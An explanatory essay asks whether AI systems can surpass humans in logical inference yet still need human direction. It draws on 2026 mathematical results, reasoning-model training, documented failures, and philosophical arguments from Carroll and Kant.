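# Reasoning Ability and General Intelligence: Whether AI Can Out-Reason Humans and Still Need Human Direction

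## The claim and the terms it depends on

In 2026 an AI system built by OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had tried the system on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain why it mattered. People chose the problem, and any use the result has is for people. The system will not teach the proof, build a career on it, or move to another subject now that this question has closed.

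Cases like this make a certain view of AI attractive. On this view an AI system can surpass people in logical inference without being generally intelligent, and such a system stays a tool that people must direct. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can surpass humans in inference.
2. General intelligence includes more than inference.
3. What inference leaves out includes the capacity to set and judge one's own aims.
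4. A system without that capacity needs human direction.

Therefore an AI system can out-reason people and remain a directed tool.

People who hold the view often state only part of it. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) contrasts humans, who have "intentions, needs and goals", with language models, whose abilities come from patterns in text. This contrast roughly corresponds to premises 2 and 3. In *Artificial intelligence’s limited ‘intelligence’*, the software engineer Shahamiri (2026) moves almost directly to the conclusion that AI is a powerful tool and humans are responsible for guiding it.

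The argument has a gap. Premises 2 and 3 concern what general intelligence covers, and neither implies that a system strong in inference will lack the rest of it. Distinct properties can still tend to occur together, as height and weight do in people. If the conclusion is only that a system *can* out-reason people and remain a tool, one real example would fill the gap. The Erdős case might be that example, provided the system lacks the capacity to set its own aims and did not merely have no occasion to use it. But people who hold this view usually make the stronger claim that AI systems will remain directed tools however well they come to reason. That claim requires the separation to hold in every future system, and none of the four premises gives a reason why it should.

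### Inference

To infer is to draw a conclusion from premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes three main kinds.

In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, all the shops in this street close on Sunday, and the bakery is in this street, so the bakery closes on Sunday.

Inductive inference rests purely on observed frequencies. In the encyclopedia's example, 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so we infer that she speaks both. The premises make this likely, but she may belong to the other 4 per cent.

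Inference to the best explanation, which philosophers also call abduction, goes from facts to whatever would best explain them. Suppose you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row. When you hear that they were just seen jogging together, you conclude that they have made up. You don't rely on statistics about joggers to reach this conclusion. Unlike a valid deduction, which stays valid whatever premises you add, this inference can fail when you learn more, for instance that the two are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

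Premise 1 compares people and machines in *reasoning capacity*, meaning how reliably, and over how many steps, someone or something draws correct inferences on a problem already stated. The restriction to stated problems matters because inference to the best explanation picks from a list of candidates, and the true explanation may not be on the list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the result "the best of a bad lot". A system could rank candidates flawlessly and still depend on someone else to think of the right ones. Evidence for premise 1 can also be more direct for some kinds of inference than for others. A finished mathematical proof is a chain of deductions, so a record of proofs supports the premise most directly for deduction, and less directly for the kind of reasoning a detective or doctor does.

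### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

Most of the systems in question are built on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers and run enormous amounts of writing through it, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to make the network better at predicting the next fragment of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To produce an answer, the program predicts a fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

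A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer. As a result, the model more often uses helpful methods, such as trying a special case or rechecking a doubtful step. It can also use the steps it has already written to work out the next one.

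Either sort of model, by itself, only produces text. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Some harnesses are minimal. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models on unsolved mathematical problems, gives them an offline collection of papers and tools such as a computer algebra system, but no internet access.

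In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an unreleased version of Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which are further runs of the model working on parts of the job. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they improved on a known partial result.

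Some of a model's apparent dependence on people comes from its harness. An ordinary chatbot stops after each reply and waits for someone to type, but the same model in a different harness may carry on for hours. It can therefore serve as a tool, which returns an output for a person to use, or as part of an agent, which takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Whether capable tools tend to become agents is a separate debate.

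### General intelligence and aims

Premise 2 is hard to assess because there is no agreed definition of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that it exists at all. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy, so a system that needed constant direction would not qualify, whatever else it could do. A looser definition, which Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* quotes and criticizes, requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It is unclear whether choosing one's aims counts as a cognitive task. Something like premises 2 and 3 follows from OpenAI's definition alone, but this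 is not evidence about any actual machine.

Premise 3 also requires distinguishing a *final goal*, which is pursued for its own sake, from a *subgoal*, which is a step towards something else. AI systems already set subgoals. In the Riemann work, one subagent spent three and a half hours on a brief that another Claude had written. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reports that the subagent found the suggested route empty, then used the same mathematical object to claim a result by a route the brief had not suggested. If "setting one's own aims" meant setting subgoals, premise 3 would not describe anything these systems lack. The premise has to be about final goals, or about judging whether a goal is worth pursuing at all.

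An episode from late 2026 gives some idea of what such judgement would involve. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper, written by one of its models, about how quickly computers can multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that it also contained a result on a different problem, which had seen no progress since the early 1970s. Zamir thought this result might matter more than the one the model had been asked for. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he concludes that an AI can complete its task without necessarily pointing out something more important that it found along the way.

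That fits premise 3, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. The abstract did mention the connection to the second problem, so the model had not hidden it. A system that sticks to its assignment may be unable to see that something else matters more, or it may only be following instructions. The people at OpenAI may not have noticed either, since Zamir said he did not know whether anyone there had reviewed the paper before it came out. The result has not yet been formally reviewed.

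### Five kinds of human direction

"Human direction" in premise 4 could mean anything from inventing the whole project to pressing a button at the end, so it helps to split the term into five contributions. Suppose a bakery chain commissions a market study on frozen bread.

- Choosing the goal. The owners want the chain to grow. They could have preferred to pay off their debts, or to stay small and go home earlier.
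- Formulating the problem. "Should we sell frozen bread?" is too vague to research. Someone turns it into a question such as how many households near two particular supermarkets would buy a frozen loaf every month at four euros.
- Steering the work. Halfway through, the interviews suggest that restaurants are keener than households. Someone decides whether to follow that lead or stick to the plan.
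- Checking the result. Someone compares the forecast with the sales of similar products, telephones a few of the people interviewed, and redoes the sums.
- Authorising the action. The board signs the lease on a freezer warehouse. Smaller permissions come earlier, such as leave to spend money on a survey or to contact the chain's customers.

The owners can make some of the five contributions in detail and others not at all. They might choose the goal and leave everything else to an AI system until the lease is ready to sign. Or they might write every interview question themselves and then sign without reading the report. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system works without the five contributions, and it is different from ability.

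The difference is clearer with a human consultant in the system's place. The consultant did not choose the bakery's goal and has no personal use for frozen bread. The client formulates the question, changes its mind partway through, checks the figures and decides what to do. Nobody infers that the consultant lacks general intelligence, because she can set her own aims and does so at home. So the fact that people supply all five contributions to an AI system does not show that the system needs them. Showing that requires a test in which people withhold some of those contributions and observe how the system performs.

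Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to say how much direction people gave. The paper on the Riemann work lists Claude as its author and credits Sumner with having "posed the problem and guided the investigation". According to Anthropic's own account, he mostly sent encouragement like "keep going". Both can be true. Claude's first 650 ideas had all failed when Sumner asked it to try again, and the second attempt produced the improved result. His messages contained almost no mathematics, but without that request the work would presumably have ended in failure. How much he steered the work therefore depends on whether steering is measured by the content of his messages or by their effect on the outcome.

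Machines can also take over only part of a contribution. Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, verifies every step of an argument that someone has translated into it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Someone still has to read and understand the statement to check that. The article also mentions that Alpöge messaged "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about whether he could make the announcement. Alpöge also needed authorisation, and that did not make him a tool.

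### Three readings of "dependent"

"Needs" is the other ambiguous word in premise 4. The claim that AI systems need human direction could mean that they can't operate without it, as an ordinary car can't move without a driver, or that they shouldn't, as a learner shouldn't drive without a supervisor. The first reading could apply only to today's systems or to all systems.

Read as a claim about the present, it means that these systems, on these tasks, do worse or fail when people withdraw one of the five contributions. This can be tested, and the answer can change as the systems do. Shahamiri's warning that companies build on "shaky foundations" if they rely on AI-written software without expert review is a claim of this kind. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) shows how such an answer can change. It profiles Tom Verhoeff, a retired Dutch mathematician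 who had worked closely with AI models on a long proof of a conjecture from 1965. In March 2026 he tried having a model prove it alone and got nothing useful. In September he asked a newer model to start afresh, and within hours it had produced the two core ideas of a much shorter proof. A claim made that spring that this problem needed a mathematician's steering would have held for only about six months.

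The second reading is that AI systems must always need direction. A list of present failures cannot establish this, because the claim also covers systems that do not exist yet. It requires an argument that there is something such systems cannot acquire. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* comes close to offering one. It argues that human intelligence is collective, embodied and ethical, and that there is "no evidence" that machines can take part in it. But a lack of evidence in a given year supports the first reading at most. Supporting the second would also require explaining why the evidence will never turn up. If systems must always need direction, then they need it now, so a single system that managed without any would refute the second reading.

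On the third reading, people *ought* to direct AI systems, whether or not the systems could work without direction. The reasons may concern safety, who answers for mistakes, or what the work is for, and none of them is evidence about what the systems can do. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to the broader ends of mathematics, as reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede hold in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and understanding. If they are right, mathematicians have a reason to stay involved in choosing problems and judging answers even when a machine could do both.

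The sentence "AI needs human direction" fits all three readings, so it is easy to confuse them, and this can lead to mistakes in both directions. Showing that a system ran for days without help doesn't refute the view that people should have been watching it. If anything, it strengthens the case for watching, because there is less need to watch a system that stops whenever people leave.

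## How far AI surpasses people in logical inference

Premise 1, that AI systems can surpass humans in inference, does not specify which humans or which inferences. AI systems could already outperform the general public on abstract logic puzzles decades ago. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2026 that they can surpass the best mathematicians on problems those mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

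### Untrained people and experts

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason described a card puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to check whether all four fit the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

Most people choose A and 4, or only A. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows anything behind an even number. When the task uses abstract letters and numbers, typically about one person in ten gets it right.

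People do far better when the content is familiar. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and asked students whom to check to enforce a minimum age for drinking beer. The logic was the same, but about three-quarters correctly picked the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Human scores in any comparison with AI therefore depend heavily on how the problem is worded.

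A short program could have solved the card puzzle in 1966 by trying every possibility. If "humans" means untrained adults doing abstract logic, then premise 1 doesn't need modern AI to be true. A correct answer from a language model adds little evidence, since the puzzle and its solution are in many textbooks and probably in the model's training data. A better test would compare AI with people who reason for a living, on problems whose answers nobody could have looked up.

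### Training on checkable answers

Reasoning models owe much of their strength on such problems to their training on checkable answers, a form of what researchers call reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Simplified a little, one round goes like this:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question whose answer is 204.
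2. Run the model on it 16 times. The model picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Let a program compare each final answer with the known one. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
4. Work out each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. Adjust the model's numbers so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes slightly more likely, and the text of the others slightly less likely.

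Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and training on that problem has no effect. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

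The model learns to reason at length without being told to. Training makes it more likely to recheck a step or try a second method, which lengthens its answers. DeepSeek gave its experimental model R1-Zero no human examples of worked reasoning at this stage of training. The model's score on a hard American school competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens (fragments of text) to thousands.

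The effect also appears in broader tests. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for the best models without reasoning training. Some of that difference may only reflect where companies spent their money. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and released R1 less than a month after V3. V3 scores 133 on the index, and R1, the reasoning model, scores 140.

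The third step in the recipe explains why AI has improved so much at mathematics and programming. A computer can compare two numbers, run code against a set of tests or check a proof in Lean millions of times for very little money. No program can settle whether a historian has found the real cause of a war. Developers can ask people or another model to grade such answers, but people are slow and models are easier to fool. Premise 1 should therefore be strongest in mathematics.

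Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Lean avoids this by checking every step of a proof.

### Problems with known answers

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world competition for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* treats these results as the stage before open research questions, whose answers are harder and slower to check.

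The olympiad is a good comparison because everyone gets the same new problems and the same time. About one contestant in ten won gold in 2025. Five contestants got full marks, but neither AI system did. The competition's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its answers, so its score was the company's own claim, although it published the proofs.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a mathematics test aimed at professionals. Epoch AI commissioned its problems from mathematicians, who wrote them so that a program could check the final answer. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5 per cent in July 2025 and at 97.6 per cent in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in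 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 of the original 50 problems. Corrections on that scale give reason to distrust small differences between scores, but they can't account for a rise from about 5 to 97.6 per cent.

There is no single human score to compare with Astra's 97.6. Each problem's author can solve it, but probably nobody could solve all 43. Astra therefore probably exceeds every individual mathematician in breadth on questions of this type. The test can't measure whether it exceeds each author in the author's own speciality, because the author always gets full marks. OpenAI also funded the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which makes the result a little less independent than it looks.

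ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2025, tests a kind of reasoning further from deduction. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Several rules usually fit the examples, so the task resembles inference to the best explanation. The designers chose puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI. At the launch, members of the public averaged about 60 per cent, while reasoning models scored in the low single digits. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is above the public's average.

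### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak and no author who already knows the method, but companies can mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the reply from Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems. He said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that he had missed.

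Bloom later helped build a stricter test. He picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on the site, looking for the most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each had to be worth a paper in a good journal. Under the rules on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The model must submit a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program confirms that the submission settles exactly the stated conjecture.

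Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems this way. GPT-6 Astra, which had an almost perfect score on Tier 4, scored 3 per cent, or two problems out of 68. The people who wrote the Tier 4 questions could answer them, whereas the Erdős problems may require a method that nobody has invented, or may be too long to solve for $300.

These 68 problems were listed because mathematicians had not solved them, though they have solved hundreds of Erdős's other problems. Solving two of the 68 therefore shows that an AI system can find proofs that people had not found, but not that it is better at mathematics overall. A fairer comparison would use problems that are new to both the system and mathematicians.

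First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, came closer to this because leading experts contributed ten problems from their own research that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports an unreleased model's attempts at all ten. The company thought at least five were likely to be correct. It had also believed another was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after outside experts reviewed it. The experts who contributed the problems had solved all ten, but not within the same few days.

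By 29 October 2026, the number of solved problems in FrontierMath Erdős had risen to 17, counting solutions by both humans and AI. Epoch AI attributes many of them to a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI used a newer model than Astra and did not have to keep to Epoch's budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from more spending.

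### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. OpenAI's staff chose it from that list after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the seven.

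OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They also had another program share each group's most useful ideas with the others. After 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the fluid's speed can become infinite if a suitable smooth force acts on it. The official version of the problem allows such a force. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

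Outsiders have good reason to accept this result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, who confirmed that the Lean code compiles and described a consensus that the proof is correct. He also said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, but that criticism is about exposition. Premise 1 requires only that the proof be a correct inference, even if it explains the result poorly.

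It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was new. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to produce an infinite speed from endless layers of well-behaved flow, but the force in their construction was not smooth enough. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suspects that OpenAI also benefited from the pair's approach, because they had used its chatbot. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models.

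The system also worked at a scale unavailable to any human mathematician. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. NPR estimates that computing the solution cost $6–10 million. The system as a whole out-reasoned every person who had worked on the problem, but that doesn't show that one copy of the model, working alone for a year, would do better than Martínez-Zoroa.

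In November, Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He picked the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes him as writing that Claude then "far outpaced me". Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof from about 17 million lines of code to 76,000, and on 26 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had checked the short version and found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results, although formal recognition is still pending.

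On the day he announced the Riemann proof, Alpöge also released a paper with Buckmaster claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. The claimed result goes beyond what OpenAI proved in September. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it, and that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

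### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. If even half of the manuscripts are correct, the evidence for premise 1 is no longer limited to a few exceptional cases.

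According to International Business Times, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It said how many problems it had tried, but did not publish the ones the model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should publish those too. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out where the model is strong or weak.

It isn't clear who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports their suggestion that the model had posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

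Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the wrong sign, while Infobae credits outside experts.

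By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. People still have to check the rest, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Asking another model doesn't help much. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes putting one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which called it "a serious hallucination". Either the manuscript or the assessment was badly wrong, but the exchange doesn't show which.

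Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. That seems reasonable given how many already have Lean proofs, but it is a guess about the 58 per cent that don't. For those, OpenAI claims results that nobody has yet refuted.

One of the unconfirmed claims has since gained some indirect support. The claim is that the zeta function, the formula at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a certain region. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so if Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is right, the manuscript's conclusion is true, though the manuscript's argument could still be wrong.

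### The Tower of Hanoi and other failures

The best-known evidence against premise 1 is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models of the time on puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

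Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks, but by about ten disks they almost never produced a correct list of moves, even when the instructions included the algorithm. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. "The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that these models lacked a general ability to reason.

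Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke, with Claude as co-author. The paper had mistakes of its own, but two of its points have held up. First, the test required models to write out every move, and some of them had stated that they were cutting the list short because of its length. Second, the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river. That puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

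The length of the solutions can't explain the whole collapse. At about ten fragments of text per move, a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs roughly 10,000 fragments, and the models had 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the tests and found that models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in smaller stages. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

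Small errors may explain much of the remaining collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error. With fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves, it has practically no chance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues (November 2025), describes a system that ran a small, non-reasoning model several times on each move and took the answer that won the vote. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making over a million moves without a mistake. So the collapse was real for a single model writing one long list in 2025, but it didn't apply to a model in a system that caught its errors.

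Rewording a problem can also cause models to make mistakes. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. When one problem asked how many kiwis were picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how the systems of late 2026 would perform. People are also sensitive to wording, as Griggs and Cox found, but hardly any adult would subtract the small kiwis. A system can therefore beat experts on hard problems and still make mistakes on easy problems that an expert would get right.

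### Inference with and without a checker

Most of the strongest results above were filtered for errors. A model may produce thousands of faulty arguments on the way to a proof, and Lean rejects them all without harm to anyone's reputation. Premise 1 holds best when a model with a great deal of computing and an automatic checker works on a problem that someone has already stated precisely. Under these conditions, AI systems have achieved results that no person had achieved before.

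The case that AI surpasses people is weaker when its reasoning hasn't been filtered for errors. Reliability is part of reasoning ability, and the manuscripts without Lean proofs are a better sample of unfiltered reasoning than the Navier–Stokes proof. The wrong sign got through whatever checks OpenAI made before publication and spread to two more papers. Human mathematicians publish errors too, but nobody has measured the two error rates on comparable work.

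Outside mathematics, the nearest thing to a test is in medicine, where diagnosis is inference to the best explanation. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (June 2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into an exercise in which a doctor or AI system asks questions, orders tests and then names a disease. Their best AI system was right in up to 85.5 per cent of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and most were generalists facing cases that a specialist would normally see. Each case also had a confirmed diagnosis to score against.

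Detectives, historians and managers often have no known answer to check their reasoning against, or get one only years later. Nobody knows whether AI systems out-reason experts in this kind of work. There is some reason to doubt it, because the systems' training method works best where a program can check the answer, but skills that a model learns from mathematics may carry over. A company could find out by having models and experts explain the same unsettled events, sealing both sets of answers, and comparing them with the facts when those emerge.

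## Why rules of inference are not enough for thinking

Several philosophers have argued that a mind with nothing but facts and rules of inference could not think at all, even about logic. This is a stronger claim than Premise 2 (that general intelligence includes more than inference), which can look like a matter of definition. The philosophers' arguments follow a common pattern. Someone proposes that a rule does a certain job in thinking. But using the rule is also a job, and a second rule for that job would itself have to be used.

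### Carroll's tortoise

The neatest of these arguments is a comic dialogue from 1895 by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise dictate three lines about a triangle, which Achilles writes in a notebook:

- A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
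- Z. Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. It does not accept that Z must be true if they are, and it asks Achilles to force it, by logic alone, to accept Z. Achilles picks out the thing that the Tortoise has refused to grant and asks it to accept that too:

- C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C down. The notebook now holds three premises instead of two, and the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Someone could believe A, B and C, it points out, and fail to see that together they lead to Z. So Achilles asks for one more line:

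- D. If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D as well. Achilles says that Logic will now take it "by the throat" and make it accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, so they need to add line E, the statement that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step 1,001 and the Tortoise expects several million more.

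The Tortoise never takes the step from A and B to Z. C seemed to help because it states that this step is a good one, but getting from A, B and C to Z requires another step of the same kind. Each line Achilles adds only makes the list of premises longer. Accepting more premises is not enough, because at some point a reader has to draw the conclusion.

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles: Introduction* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017) reports that nobody answered Carroll in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. The usual moral, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch goes further in a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*. He writes that learning to infer "is learning to do something", and that no set of written precepts can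 sum up a human activity.

This problem doesn't arise for computers. When Lean checks a proof, the program itself carries out the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then Z" to "Z", so the rule doesn't have to be another line in the file. Carroll's argument shows that inferring is something a system does, and machines have been doing it for decades.

A reasoning model's written steps resemble Achilles' notebook, and the network's computation produces each step from the ones before it. Including a rule in the text doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, models made wrong moves even when their instructions included the algorithm.

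### Kant and Ryle on using rules

Carroll's Tortoise already has the relevant premises in front of it. Immanuel Kant had asked about an earlier step in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He asked how anyone can tell that a rule applies to the case at hand.

Suppose a doctor knows the rule that pain from the heart needs urgent treatment, and a patient comes in with an aching jaw. A second rule might be that pain counts as heart pain if it spreads to the jaw and gets worse with effort. The doctor then has to decide whether this vague ache has "spread", and whether one flight of stairs was "effort". A third rule could define those words, but the doctor would have to match the words of the definition to the patient too. Kant called the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule "judgement", and he concluded that it "can be practised only, and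 cannot be taught". A physician or a judge may know the rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them. Kant called this failing "stupidity", and thought it had no cure and was fairly common among the learned.

Kant's argument rules out teaching judgement by rules, but it leaves room for examples, which he thought sharpened judgement. He compared them to a go-cart, the frame that held up small children as they learned to walk. Teaching by example is fairly close to how developers train neural networks. Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for recognising a dog in a photograph, but a network can learn to do it from a large number of pictures. Kant would probably have objected that examples only develop a talent the learner already has. He also warned that they accustom people to using rules "rather as formulas than as principles". The mistake with the small kiwis looks like a case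 of this, since school problems often require subtracting a number that describes part of a group.

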